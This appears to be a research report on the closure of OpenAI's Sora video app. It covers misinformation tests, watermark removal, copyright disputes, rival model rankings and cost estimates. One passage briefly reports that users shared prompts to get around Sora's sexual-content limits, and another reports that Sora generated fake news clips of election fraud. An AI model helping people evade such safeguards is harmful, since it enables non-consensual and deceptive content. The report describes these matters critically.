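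Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. The 16 included all five claims that came from Russian influence operations, and several of those videos showed election fraud in Moldova that had never happened. Most of the 16 videos looked like news broadcasts, with an invented presenter reading out the claim. Sora refused to make videos for the other four claims, including one that linked Covid vaccines to cancer, but Rubinson and Chomnalez could find no pattern in its refusals.

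The 80% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 20 claims, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 60% to above 90%. The analysts also left out six claims about named public officials because OpenAI's stated policy was to block them. If they had included those six and Sora had refused them all, the rate would have been 62%. Two people with no special skills could still get convincing false news reports from the app in minutes, but the analysts did not test a rival model, so the result does not show that Sora was worse than others.

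NewsGuard found three Sora clips that appeared to show police pepper-spraying left-wing protesters. The clips drew millions of views across X, Instagram and TikTok, and many viewers believed they were real even though the Sora watermark was still visible.

OpenAI relied heavily on that watermark, a small logo that moved around the picture. Within about a week of the launch, free tools could remove it. Rubinson and Chomnalez tried one that took about four minutes and left a slight blur. OpenAI also attached hidden data to each file and had internal search tools that could trace a clip back to Sora, but a viewer on TikTok could not use those search tools.

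NewsGuard then tested whether chatbots could spot the fakes. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) removed the watermarks from 20 Sora videos of false claims and asked three chatbots both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each one. Grok failed to identify the clips as AI-generated in 95% of its 40 answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. With the watermark in place, Gemini made no mistakes, ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the time and Grok 30%. Grok once attributed a clip to "Sora News", which does not exist.

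The test counted a refusal to answer as a failure, though the chatbots seldom said they could not judge a video. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT cannot tell whether a video is AI-generated. The results therefore show what happened when an ordinary user asked a chatbot for help, but are a poor guide to how well specialised detection software would have done.

Evidence on the abuse of women's images is more limited. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025), a newsletter on misinformation, reported that users were sharing prompts to get past Sora's limits on sexual content. It also cited a civil rights group that had documented misogyny, racism and homophobia on the app, which the group blamed on the lack of an explicit ban on "targeted hate". Neither finding shows how many women appeared in sexual or degrading clips without their consent. Cameo controls did not help people whose faces other users had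 generated without a cameo.

Another complaint is that closing Sora gave no redress to the people the app had harmed. OpenAI stopped users from making new clips, but copies of existing ones remained on other services, and the people shown in them would have to ask each company to remove them. People who had made a cameo presumably also lost the app's list of clips that contained it.

### How far the disputes led to the closure

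The strongest evidence that the disputes directly influenced OpenAI is that some of its staff worried about the effect on its brand. Their concern would have become more pressing as the company prepared to sell shares, because its most promising customers were businesses, which might not want to buy from a company known for fake videos of Martin Luther King. But the staff's worries don't show that the disputes were the deciding factor in closing Sora.

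The timing suggests that the disputes did not directly cause the closure. Most of them broke out in October 2025, and OpenAI responded by changing its rules. By December, Disney, one of the most protective copyright owners in the world, had agreed to license its characters, which gave OpenAI its best answer yet to the copyright complaints. If OpenAI had wanted to avoid legal disputes with Hollywood, it would have had more reason to close Sora in October than in March.

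OpenAI also closed more than legal caution required. It withdrew the API, even though stricter rules made the API much less of a legal risk than the app. It gave developers six months' notice, which would have been strange if it thought the models themselves were a legal danger. It also kept its image generator, despite similar copyright complaints.

Reporting on the decision attributes it to other causes. Jin and Toonkel put the need for chips first, and Bloomberg Law described the closure as part of an effort to simplify OpenAI's product range. Removing a legal risk before a share sale was probably a welcome side effect.

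The disputes mattered more for how they limited the app. When OpenAI restricted famous characters in October, it had no licensed ones to replace them, and Disney's never arrived. The restrictions came too early to explain the whole fall in downloads, but they removed one reason for people to return.

Heath reported trouble with content deals, but how far the disputes caused this is less clear. Agencies that had just withdrawn all their clients from Sora were unlikely to agree to deals easily. Yet the opt-out launch did not stop Disney from signing, and some owners may have held back because of price or a general distrust of AI. Even Disney's licence excluded actors' faces and voices, so it would have restored only part of what users made in the first week.

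Some of Sora's early popularity came from characters and people that OpenAI had no right to offer. The company could not have kept that first week's material for long without permission, even if the complaints had been quieter. The disputes therefore mostly exposed a weakness that Sora already had. Once OpenAI had to get permission and pay for what users wanted, Sora was worth less to the company, and by March it was easier to give up when other teams needed the chips.

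## The view that rivals had already overtaken Sora

On this view, OpenAI left video because it was losing to rivals. Google was already strong, and in February 2026 two Chinese companies that own short-video apps released new models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, released Seedance 2.0, and Kuaishou released Kling 3.0. Sacra argued that these three companies had taken the lead before OpenAI announced the closure. To catch up, OpenAI would have had to pay for another large training run, with no guarantee of staying ahead for long.

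Rankings differ on how far behind Sora was. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, Sora 2 Pro stood 19th on a leaderboard from the testing firm Artificial Analysis around the time of the closure. Arena (2026), a site where people vote on AI models, ranked OpenAI's best model fourth on 6 March, less than three weeks before the announcement.

### How voters rank video models

Artificial Analysis and Arena use similar methods. A voter sees two clips that different models made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one. The site turns many such votes into an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. A model gains points when it wins and loses them when it loses, and it gains more for beating a highly rated opponent. If model A has a rating of R_A and model B a rating of R_B, the share of votes A should win against B is:

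1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead about 76%.

Each rating has a margin of error because it is based on a sample of votes. On Arena's board of 6 March, Google's Veo 3.1 had the highest rating, 1381 ± 16, and Sora 2 Pro had 1367 ± 9. By the formula, that gap means voters would have preferred Veo in only about 52% of comparisons, and Arena put Sora 2 Pro's true rank anywhere from first to eighth. In late January, according to Arena, OpenAI's best model had shared the top rating with one of Google's.

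The table gives the position of each company's best model. The model names for March come from CodeSOTA's *AI Video Generation Arena* (2026), and the last column comes from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* as of about June.

| Company | Arena, 6 March | Arena, 12 May | Artificial Analysis, with sound, about June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1st (Veo 3.1) | 3rd | 4th (Veo 3.1) |
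| OpenAI | 4th (Sora 2 Pro) | 4th | 9th (Sora 2) |
| Alibaba | 8th (Wan 2.6) | 2nd | 1st equal (HappyHorse 1.0) |
| ByteDance | 13th (Seedance 1.5 Pro) | 1st | 1st equal (Seedance 2.0) |
| Kuaishou | 16th (Kling 2.5 Turbo) | Below 12th | 3rd (Kling 3.0 Omni) |
| Runway | 18th (Gen-4.5) | Below 12th | Not listed |

OpenAI's best rating on Arena hardly changed, from 1370 in January to 1367 in March and 1368 in May, while other models improved. By 12 May, Arena gave ByteDance's best model 1457 points, enough to beat OpenAI's in about 63% of comparisons.

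### Why one board had Sora fourth and another 19th

Timing explains part of the difference. Arena lists a new model only after it has collected enough votes, and its 6 March leaderboard included neither Seedance 2.0 nor Kling 3.0, the two most important new rivals. Sora's fourth place therefore overstated its standing.

Sound explains much of the rest. Artificial Analysis ranks clips with and without sound separately. Sora 2 Pro was 13th of 23 models on the board with sound in June, so its 19th place in March was probably on the silent board, which leaves out Sora 2's synchronized sound, one of its strengths. On Arena's March board, Google's older Veo 3 rated 84 points higher with sound than without. CodeSOTA said Sora was behind Google because it lacked sound, but Sora 2 does generate sound.

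Chinese companies were ahead on Artificial Analysis' silent board. Two weeks after OpenAI announced the closure, Magic Hour (2026), a company that sells video tools, published a top five of Seedance 2.0, SkyReels V4, Kling 3.0, PixVerse V6 and Kling 3.0 Omni. All five are Chinese, and their ratings closely match those on the silent board.

Ranks can also make small differences look large. Eight models were ahead of the standard Sora 2 on the June leaderboard for clips with sound, but they came from only four companies. Third place and 14th were 33 points apart, so voters would have preferred the third model to the 14th only about 55% of the time. Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse were much further ahead, and each would have beaten Sora 2 Pro about 69% of the time. Alibaba released HappyHorse in April, after OpenAI had announced the closure, so in March Seedance 2.0 was probably the only model with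 a clear lead over Sora on clips with sound.

Sora 2 Pro's price was a bigger problem. The model cost developers $30 per minute of video, more than any other on the June board. Grok Imagine, from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $4.20 and had a slightly higher rating. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reported that Grok Imagine had topped Artificial Analysis' rankings when xAI launched it. OpenAI also offered an updated version of the standard Sora 2 for $6 a minute, and voters liked it about as much as Sora 2 Pro, which weakened the case for paying five times as much for Pro.

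### How the ranking stands now

The lead has kept changing since OpenAI left. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered Arena's video ranking in the top three at the start of September, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the results by the Chinese technology site IT之家. By mid-November it had fallen to eighth, just behind Seedance 2.0 and Seedance 2.5, IT之家 reported. Google had taken first place on 5 November, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a comparison of Chinese video models.

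Artificial Analysis's rankings have different leaders. At the end of September, Utopai X, an American film company's model, was second in the text-to-video ranking and first among American models, according to 机器之心's *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型？* (2026). In late November, the Chinese startup Sand.ai reached the top of the image-to-video ranking, in which models animate a still picture, with MAGI-2. 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) put the price of a 30-second high-definition MAGI-2 clip at 15 yuan, or about $2.

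The new ratings are not directly comparable with those from the spring. In June, Artificial Analysis invited visitors to vote, whereas its *Video Model Comparisons* now describes votes by "validated private evaluators". This sort of change may affect how models rank against each other. LTX-2.3 Fast, from the software company Lightricks, rated above the company's LTX-2.3 Pro in June, but below it in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, a newer ranking of models that anyone can download.

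Voters also judge one short clip at a time, while films combine many shots. DoNews described creators who found that a character's face changed between shots, or that the Chinese text on a shop sign was nonsense. Each failed attempt costs money, so a model that wins more votes may still cost more per usable scene.

### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance released the first Seedance in June 2025 and version 2.0 in February 2026. The main novelty of version 2.0 was the range of material a user could supply. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) describes a model that accepts text, images, audio and video together. A user can supply a photograph to fix a character's appearance, a video to show how the character should move and a recording to set the rhythm. The model generates the picture and sound together. ByteDance said that version 2.0 handled physics and complicated movement much better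 than its predecessor.

Seedance's clips lasted up to 15 seconds, compared with 25 for Sora 2 Pro. The Keyword, a marketing news site, gave a limit of 20 seconds, but that appears to be an error. Developers could buy Seedance clips through resellers for $0.30 a second, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, although at a lower resolution than Sora 2 Pro's best.

The model became famous for clips of people who had not agreed to appear in them. One showed Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise, another put Will Smith in battle with a spaghetti monster, and a third turned the cast of *Friends* into otters. After seeing the fight, Rhett Reese, a co-writer of *Deadpool & Wolverine*, wrote, "It's likely over for us." How much of that fight the model invented is uncertain. The software developer Aron Peterson asked whether the clip's creator had started from real footage, since ByteDance's own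 examples included a fight that stuntmen had performed in front of a green screen. Copying movement from a video is easier for a model than generating it from a written prompt.

Opinion in China was more favorable. The film director Jia Zhangke posted a video that remade classic scenes from his own films and said he had made it with ByteDance's Doubao chatbot.

### Hollywood's dispute with ByteDance

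Hollywood reacted within days. On 13 February, Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter that accused it of training Seedance on Disney's works without paying. Paramount Skydance complained of "blatant infringement" of *Star Trek*, *South Park* and *Dora the Explorer*. The Motion Picture Association denounced the model and sent its own letter later that month.

ByteDance replied on 16 February that it respected intellectual property rights and would strengthen its safeguards. When it brought Seedance 2.0 to CapCut, its video editing app, it added a watermark and blocked users from uploading pictures of real faces or copyrighted characters, as *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported. Blocking these uploads doesn't by itself stop users from describing a famous character in words. On 16 March, two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch, told ByteDance to shut Seedance down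 and add proper safeguards. ByteDance later released a new version.

The dispute resembles Sora's first month, but OpenAI left the video market after reaching a deal with Disney by December, while ByteDance stayed even though it was still in dispute with Disney. This weakens the case that copyright complaints drive companies out of the market, though an American company preparing to sell shares may have had more to fear from them.

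Seedance was so popular that ByteDance, like OpenAI, received more requests for its video model than its chips could handle, but ByteDance chose to continue with it. A week after the launch, users were waiting more than ten hours a day in queues, according to 钛媒体's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了*.

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, having planned it for early that month. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) describes clips of up to 30 seconds, which users can extend repeatedly, and up to 50 reference files (30 images, 10 videos and 10 recordings). Users can also change part of a finished clip without regenerating the rest. Seedance 3.0 may follow in late December, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026).

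### Kling and the other Chinese models

Kuaishou, whose short-video app competes with ByteDance's in China, opened its AI video model Kling to international users in 2024 and released Kling 3.0 in February 2026. On 28 September, it began testing Kling 4.0, which generates 30-second clips in 4K, according to 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*. It opened the model to everyone on 15 October.

Some Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without paying its developer for each clip. The prices below are for different resolutions, so they are only roughly comparable.

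| Model | Company | Release | Price per minute | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.6 | Alibaba | December 2025 | $9 | No |
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | February 2026 | $18 | No |
| Kling 3.0 | Kuaishou | February 2026 | $20.16 | No |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | Alibaba | April 2026 | – | Promised, but not out by June |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | July 2026 | $4.80 | Yes |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | Summer 2026 | – | Probably not |
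| MAGI-2 | Sand.ai | November 2026 | About $4 | Promised |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Tencent | By March 2026 | – | Yes |

Alibaba described HappyHorse on its web page as "fully open-sourced" when it had not yet released the model's weights, as RCTV noted. It did publish the weights of the older Wan 2.2, under a licence that allows commercial use. Wan 3.0 is missing from the top of Artificial Analysis' ranking of downloadable models, which suggests that its weights are not public, since a model this good would otherwise appear there.

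Wan 3.0 led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for video with sound around September, rated 1242, according to Build Fast with AI. It can generate 30 seconds of video in one piece and accepts a PDF as input. Le Recul's French comparison, *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash VS Wan 3.0*, noted that Google's model reached 40 seconds only by joining ten-second shots. It also credited Alibaba with publishing a list of Wan 3.0's weaknesses.

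MiniMax, which several Hollywood studios are suing over its earlier video generator, did best in an October test of Chinese models by SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing group. MiniMax's H3 model scored 71.46 for animating still images, ahead of Wan 3.0 (66.63), Seedance 2.5 (64.63) and a version of Kling 3.0 (64.06). A Google model, included only for reference, scored 67.38. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) explained that SuperCLUE gave no points when a model's rules prevented it from making a clip. Seedance 2.5 lost marks this way, partly because it restricts videos of real people. The safeguards that Hollywood wanted can therefore lower a model's score regardless of how good its videos look.

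Tencent has been less prominent. Its HunyuanVideo 1.5 ranked 27th on Arena in March, nearly 200 points behind Sora 2 Pro. In November, Tencent became a shareholder in Kling, along with Alibaba's cloud business and Baidu.

Downloadable models were not yet a serious threat to Sora when OpenAI decided to close it. The best one on Arena's March leaderboard would have lost to Sora 2 Pro about three times out of four. MiniMax's H3, released four months later, now leads the spring's downloadable models by more than 250 points. OpenAI may have expected future competition of this kind to force prices down.

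### Chinese world models

A video generator makes a finished clip, whereas an interactive world model has to keep producing the scene as the user acts in it. If the user turns left, the model must quickly show what is there, and it must show the same room as before when the user turns back. A model can make a perfect-looking clip without being able to do any of this.

The Chinese company behind PixVerse released a model of this sort, PixVerse R1, in January 2026. 王 (2026), in *三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？*, called it the first world model to run in real time at 1080p, meaning that the picture keeps up with the user, who does not have to wait for a clip to render. The claim is limited to 1080p, so another company may have released a real-time world model earlier at a different resolution. It also does not cover how long a scene stays consistent, which matters more than sharpness for training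 robots.

Tan Dai, the head of ByteDance's cloud business, described film and short dramas as a small use of AI video and called Seedance a foundation for building world models, according to 财新's *字节跳动将发布Seedance 2.5 增强生成时长和分辨率* (2026). OpenAI had made much the same argument for Sora, but both companies were describing what they intended to do.

The public rankings cannot show whether China leads here, because voters watch finished clips and can't act in the scene. Company demonstrations are only suggestive. Sand.ai said MAGI-2 had solved a 9-by-9 sudoku by filling in the numbers in a video, without a language model. The model may therefore have some ability to follow rules, but a sudoku doesn't test physics, such as whether a glass breaks realistically. Physics was still a general weakness in 2025, when researchers tested ten commercial and open video models. All ten scored below 0.60 on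 average in each of 12 categories of physical law.

### Whether owning a video platform decides the race

Sacra, an investment-research firm, attributed the lead of ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou to the platforms they own. It estimated that TikTok, YouTube and Kuaishou's apps receive 1,000 terabytes of new videos a day. The companies also know which videos people finish and which they skip. In Sacra's account, both the videos and the viewing data serve as training data, whereas OpenAI had to make deals with companies such as Shutterstock and Disney. The platforms also provide an audience for AI-generated clips.

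The ownership of the platforms is documented, but the claim about ByteDance's training data is an inference. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, ByteDance has not disclosed what it used to train Seedance 2.0 or how. The Disney agreement is also a poor example of a data deal. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that OpenAI would train its models on Disney footage, but the terms Disney announced covered characters that users could generate and did not list a right to train on footage.

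The results don't fit the theory very well either. ByteDance and Kuaishou had owned their apps for years, yet in early March their best models on Arena were still more than 100 points behind Sora 2 Pro. Meta, which owns Instagram, had no model on that leaderboard. Sand.ai, MiniMax and Utopai have since done well without a platform like TikTok. A large supply of video probably helps, but it isn't necessary, and it didn't put ByteDance ahead until the company had a better model.

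OpenAI may also have had more video than Sacra's account implies. If the YouTube creators suing it are right, it could obtain their videos without owning the platform. It could not have obtained YouTube's private records of how long people watched, which might help teach a model what viewers like. No published test shows how much difference these records make.

The part of the argument about audiences has better support. ByteDance put Seedance into CapCut, so a user can generate a clip, edit it and post it on TikTok without leaving ByteDance's products. Sacra thought the lack of a proper editing app hurt Sora, although OpenAI had just announced some editing tools. Most viewers of Sora's clips also watched them on rivals' apps, and a better model would not have changed that.

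### Whether falling behind explains the exit

OpenAI does not leave every market in which it trails. It was also behind Anthropic in coding, and there it decided to spend more. In mid-November, after months of extra investment, its best model was still fifth on Arena's ranking for building websites, behind three models from Anthropic and one from Google, according to IT之家. Ranks on different leaderboards are not directly comparable.

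A worse model did not drive away the app's users either. Downloads fell steeply in December and January, when OpenAI was still level with Google at the top of Arena and ByteDance had not yet released Seedance 2.0.

The new competition could still have influenced the decision by making it more expensive to stay in the video market. Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 came out a few weeks before OpenAI cancelled its next video training run, which is consistent with this explanation. Their developers then each released another major version within eight months, a pace OpenAI would have had to match to stay near the top. OpenAI faced the same pressure in coding, but it expected customers there to pay enough to justify keeping up.

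## What Sora cost to run

Estimates of what Sora cost OpenAI differ by a factor of 15. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was losing about $1 million a day, while a widely repeated Forbes estimate put its cost at about $15 million a day. The higher figure would have given OpenAI reason to close Sora even if it had spare chips, but OpenAI could afford the lower one, in which case the argument for closing Sora depends on what else OpenAI could do with the chips.

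The Journal's figure is more credible, although it comes from one unnamed person. It would be a heavy loss for an app of Sora's size but a minor one for OpenAI.

### Why a clip takes so much computing

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while Sora worked on a whole clip at once and went over it many times. Sora's design is called a diffusion transformer, and the interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* credited Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, with inventing it.

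The computation required depends mainly on how many patches the clip contains. OpenAI has not published Sora 2's settings, so the following illustrative example uses the compression of Wan 2.1, an open model from Alibaba.

Take a 10-second clip at 24 frames a second and 1280×720 pixels. It has 240 frames and about 221 million pixels in all. The model compresses it 4 times in time and 16 times along each side of the picture:

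(240 / 4) × (1280 / 16) × (720 / 16) = 60 × 80 × 45 = 216,000 patches

The patches have to be consistent with one another. If a juggler throws a ball in one second, it has to come down in the next, and the juggler has to have the same face throughout. The model therefore compares every patch with every other, an operation called self-attention. With 216,000 patches, that makes about 47 billion pairs. The model repeats this comparison in each of its few dozen layers, and it runs all the layers again at every step of removing noise. Fifty steps is a common setting, and many models run each step twice, once with the prompt and once without, to make the clip follow the prompt more closely.

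Doubling the clip to 20 seconds doubles the patches to 432,000 and quadruples the pairs to about 187 billion. Doubling both the width and height instead gives four times as many patches and 16 times as many pairs. A five-second clip at 480p has only about 48,000 patches and about a twentieth as many pairs as the example. An average cost per clip therefore means little without the length and resolution.

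In *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) calculated how much arithmetic each part of Wan 2.1 requires. Some of it, such as processing each patch on its own, only doubles when the number of patches doubles. But comparisons between patches make up most of the work in long clips. By their formula, the smaller version of Wan would need about 3.9 times as much computing for the 20-second clip as for the 10-second one.

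They then tested the formula by running the model at resolutions from 256×256 to 3520×1980, with 4 to 100 frames and 1 to 200 steps. The formula's predictions of energy use were off by an average of about 12% when they varied the resolution, 7% when they varied the length and 2% when they varied the number of steps. Time and energy rose with the square of the clip's length, as predicted, and in direct proportion to the number of steps.

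Sora may have avoided some of this work, for instance by comparing each patch only with nearby ones, which can make a video less consistent. OpenAI has not said whether Sora did this, but the company warned developers that longer clips and 1080p clips could take "materially longer" to finish.

### Measurements of open models

Nobody outside OpenAI could measure Sora directly, but researchers can run open models on their own chips. Delavande and colleagues timed seven such models on a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, using each model's default settings. In the table, labels such as 14B give a model's size in billions of parameters.

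| Model | Clip | Time | Energy used by the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 14B | 5.4 seconds, 720p | 31 minutes | 360 Wh |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 5.4 seconds, 720p | 7 minutes | 79 Wh |
| Mochi 1 | 2.8 seconds, 480p | 4 minutes | 45 Wh |
| CogVideoX-5B | 6.1 seconds, 480p | 2 minutes | 22 Wh |
| CogVideoX-2B | 6.1 seconds, 480p | 51 seconds | 8 Wh |
| LTX-Video | 5 seconds, 512p | 10 seconds | 3 Wh |
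| AnimateDiff | 1.6 seconds, 512p | 0.7 seconds | 0.1 Wh |

For comparison, a large laptop battery holds about 90 watt-hours (Wh). The larger of the two versions of Wan took more than four times as long as the smaller one to make clips of the same length and resolution. Sora's cost therefore also depended on its size, which OpenAI has never disclosed.

Newer measurements cover a similar range, from 7 to 322 Wh per clip. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used software closer to what a company would run and included Nvidia's newer B200 chip. Tencent's HunyuanVideo used the most energy, largely because it made 129 frames at 720p. CogVideoX 1.5 used more than the much larger Wan 2.1 14B because its frames had more pixels. Moving from the H100 to the B200 saved little energy on video, a median of 4% when both chips had to meet the same time limit.

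In the same experiments, language models used about 0.05 Wh on average for an ordinary chat answer and about 1.3 Wh for an answer to a hard problem that they first reasoned through at length. One HunyuanVideo clip used as much energy as about 250 of these reasoned answers, or more than 6,000 chat answers. The gap with coding agents is probably much smaller, since an agent may take hundreds of reasoning steps on one task.

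Measurements of the same model can also differ. *TPD* (2026), a paper on controlling the order of events in a clip, reports 114 seconds for Mochi on an H100, less than half the time that Delavande and colleagues recorded. It gives 396 seconds for HunyuanVideo. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) cites MIT Technology Review for earlier experiments by Luccioni, in which CogVideoX used 3.4 million joules, or about 940 Wh, for five seconds of video. That is more than 40 times the CogVideoX-5B figure in the table. Part of the gap may come from the version tested, since CogVideoX 1.5 makes pictures with three times as many pixels, which alone would mean about nine times as many comparisons. The rest may come from longer clips or less efficient software.

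Electricity is only a small part of the expense. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 360 Wh that Wan 2.1 14B used would cost less than 4 cents, while renting the chip for those 31 minutes at $2 an hour would cost just over a dollar. Each clip OpenAI made used time on its chips, which was scarce and expensive.

### Where the $15 million came from

Forbes published its estimate in the autumn of 2025, when the app was at its most popular. It relied on Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, who thought a ten-second clip could cost OpenAI about $1.30. According to the Forbes passage that Windows Central quoted, he assumed that each clip took around 40 minutes of chip time, for example eight to ten minutes on four chips, and that a chip cost just under $2 an hour to rent.

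Forbes then multiplied this by a number of clips based on an estimated 4.5 million app users. Dividing $15 million by $1.30 gives about 11.5 million clips a day, or 2.6 per user.

Forbes presented the result as a possible cost, and Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* noted that the estimate relied on "several moving targets", such as chip prices and the number of clips. Other outlets repeated the figure with much less caution. Windows Central wrote that OpenAI "spends around $1.30" on a ten-second video, as if the company had published the number.

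Mathivanan's chip price was reasonable, and perhaps low. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), a study of the environmental effects of AI video, found market prices for H100-class chips equivalent to about $2 to $8 an hour. OpenAI buys enough that it should pay near the bottom of that range.

Mathivanan's assumption of 40 minutes of chip time is harder to check. Coignion and colleagues calculated that Wan 2.1 1.3B, without any of the shortcuts that commercial services use, would need about 31 minutes on an H100 to generate an eight-second 720p clip. The formula from Delavande and colleagues gives about 48 minutes for a ten-second clip. Mathivanan's figure is therefore close to what a small research model would need with unoptimised software.

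Commercial services can run video models much more efficiently. Reusing intermediate results between steps can make Wan up to 1.6 times as fast, and storing its numbers less precisely makes it about 1.3 times as fast, according to figures from Wan's developers quoted by Delavande and colleagues. Energy estimates for commercial models by Jegham, Gamazaychikov and Luccioni, which Coignion and colleagues cite, imply that a ten-second clip would take about 13 minutes of H100 time on ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 and about 4 minutes on Google's Veo 3. But those estimates are also inferred from outside the companies, and Sora 2 may have been a larger model than either. The true cost could be 15 cents a clip or more than $1.30.

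The number of clips is the weakest part of the Forbes estimate. At least 4.5 million people may have installed the app by then, but Similarweb estimated that only about a million opened it on its busiest days. To make the estimated 11.5 million clips a day, those users would have had to average 11 or 12 each, counting those who only watched. By early 2026, with about 500,000 daily users, they would have had to average 23, when free users could make only five or six.

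Coignion and colleagues crawled Sora's public feed for 54 days between February and April 2026 and recorded about 3.3 million videos, or 61,000 a day. To reach the Forbes total, Sora would have had to generate nearly 190 clips for every public one. Many users kept their clips private or discarded them, so the true total was certainly higher than 61,000 a day, but that ratio is hard to believe.

The crawl may have missed much of the app, though. Of the videos it recorded, 76% lasted five seconds, 80% were at 480p, and none was longer than 20 seconds. Those settings were typical of the first Sora on the web, whereas clips in the app usually lasted about ten seconds. The crawl is therefore better evidence that Sora was small by 2026 than of the exact number of clips.

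OpenAI's accounts make the $15 million figure look too high as well. The company spent $34 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $19 billion went on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing. That left about $9 billion for everything else, including running ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people. At $15 million a day, Sora would have cost about $5.5 billion over a full year, more than half of that $9 billion. OpenAI might have spent at this rate for a few days in October or November, but it is very unlikely to have done so for months.

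### What OpenAI charged

OpenAI's prices are the only exact figures it published about Sora's economics. In the API, OpenAI charged $0.10 a second for the standard Sora 2 model, or $1 for a ten-second clip. Sora 2 Pro cost $0.30 a second at 720p, $0.50 at a slightly larger size and $0.70 at 1080p. OpenAI also listed half-price rates for all of these, presumably for jobs that could wait until chips were free.

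Forbes thought the $1 price supported its cost estimate of $1.30 a clip, assuming OpenAI was not yet trying to profit from the API. This is weak support, because a company may sell below cost to attract customers, or well above it if they have few alternatives. A price of $1 is compatible with a cost of 20 cents or $2. The app's price is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI sold extra clips there for 40 cents each, so it lost 90 cents on each one if a clip cost $1.30.

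The prices also rose more slowly than the work of comparing every patch with every other. A 1080p picture has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p one and would need about five times as many comparisons, but OpenAI charged 2.3 times as much for it. A 20-second clip would need four times as many comparisons as a ten-second one, but it cost twice as much. Sora may have limited its comparisons to save work, or OpenAI may have preferred a simple price list and earned less, or lost more, on long clips.

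Dividing a clip's price by the chip time it used gives a rough estimate of Sora's revenue per chip-hour. If each clip took 40 minutes of chip time, as Mathivanan assumed, standard API sales brought in $1.50 per chip-hour and clips sold in the app brought in 60 cents, while the chip cost nearly $2 an hour to rent. Free clips brought in nothing directly. If Sora was as efficient as Seedance 1.5, API sales would have brought in about $4.50 per chip-hour, more than twice the rent. The API could therefore have been profitable while the app lost money, which would help explain why OpenAI was in less of a hurry to close the API.

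On 30 October 2025, about when OpenAI began selling extra clips, Peebles wrote publicly that the "economics are currently completely unsustainable," as quoted by Futurism. He knew the real numbers and had little reason to criticise his own product, so the remark is good evidence that the app was losing money that autumn. But he did have a reason to emphasise the problem, because OpenAI was asking people to pay for something that had been free. He gave no figure, so the remark is as consistent with a loss of $1 million a day as with one of $15 million, and "currently" left room for costs to fall.

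### The loss of $1 million a day

The Journal's figure comes from one sentence, which Kotaku quoted, in which Jin and Toonkel put the loss at "roughly a million dollars a day". They had several sources inside OpenAI but attributed the figure to only one, whom they did not name. They did not say which months it covered or what it included.

The Decoder reported that Sora was "costing" $1 million a day. That would be a smaller problem than losing $1 million a day, because revenue would have covered some of the cost. If Sora brought in $200,000 a day from subscriptions and the API, for example, a daily loss of $1 million would mean that it cost $1.2 million a day to run.

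Even so, one can check whether $1 million is plausible by calculating how many clips it would pay for. The assumptions in the table are that a chip costs $2 an hour, every clip lasts ten seconds at 720p and 500,000 people use the app each day. The chip times for Wan, Seedance and Veo are scaled up from eight-second clips.

| If Sora was as efficient as | Chip time per clip | Cost per clip | Clips for $1 million | Clips per daily user |
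|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 1.3B, unoptimised | 48 minutes | $1.60 | 0.6 million | 1.3 |
| Mathivanan assumed | 40 minutes | $1.33 | 0.75 million | 1.5 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 13 minutes | $0.45 | 2.2 million | 4.5 |
| Veo 3 | 4 minutes | $0.13 | 7.4 million | 15 |

An average of one or two clips per daily user seems realistic for an app where some people only watched and others made several clips a day. An average of 4.5 would mean nearly everyone was using up the free allowance, and an average of 15 would far exceed it. So if the Journal's source was right, either Sora's clips cost more to make than Seedance's, or the loss included large costs other than making clips.

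The cost probably included more than the computing used to make each clip. OpenAI had to keep enough chips ready for Sora's busiest hours, and Coignion and colleagues found that the average rate of public clips was 62% of the peak rate. If the spare chips otherwise sat idle, each clip would have cost about 1.6 times as much as it would with the chips always busy. OpenAI also had to pay for staff, storage and checking clips for banned content.

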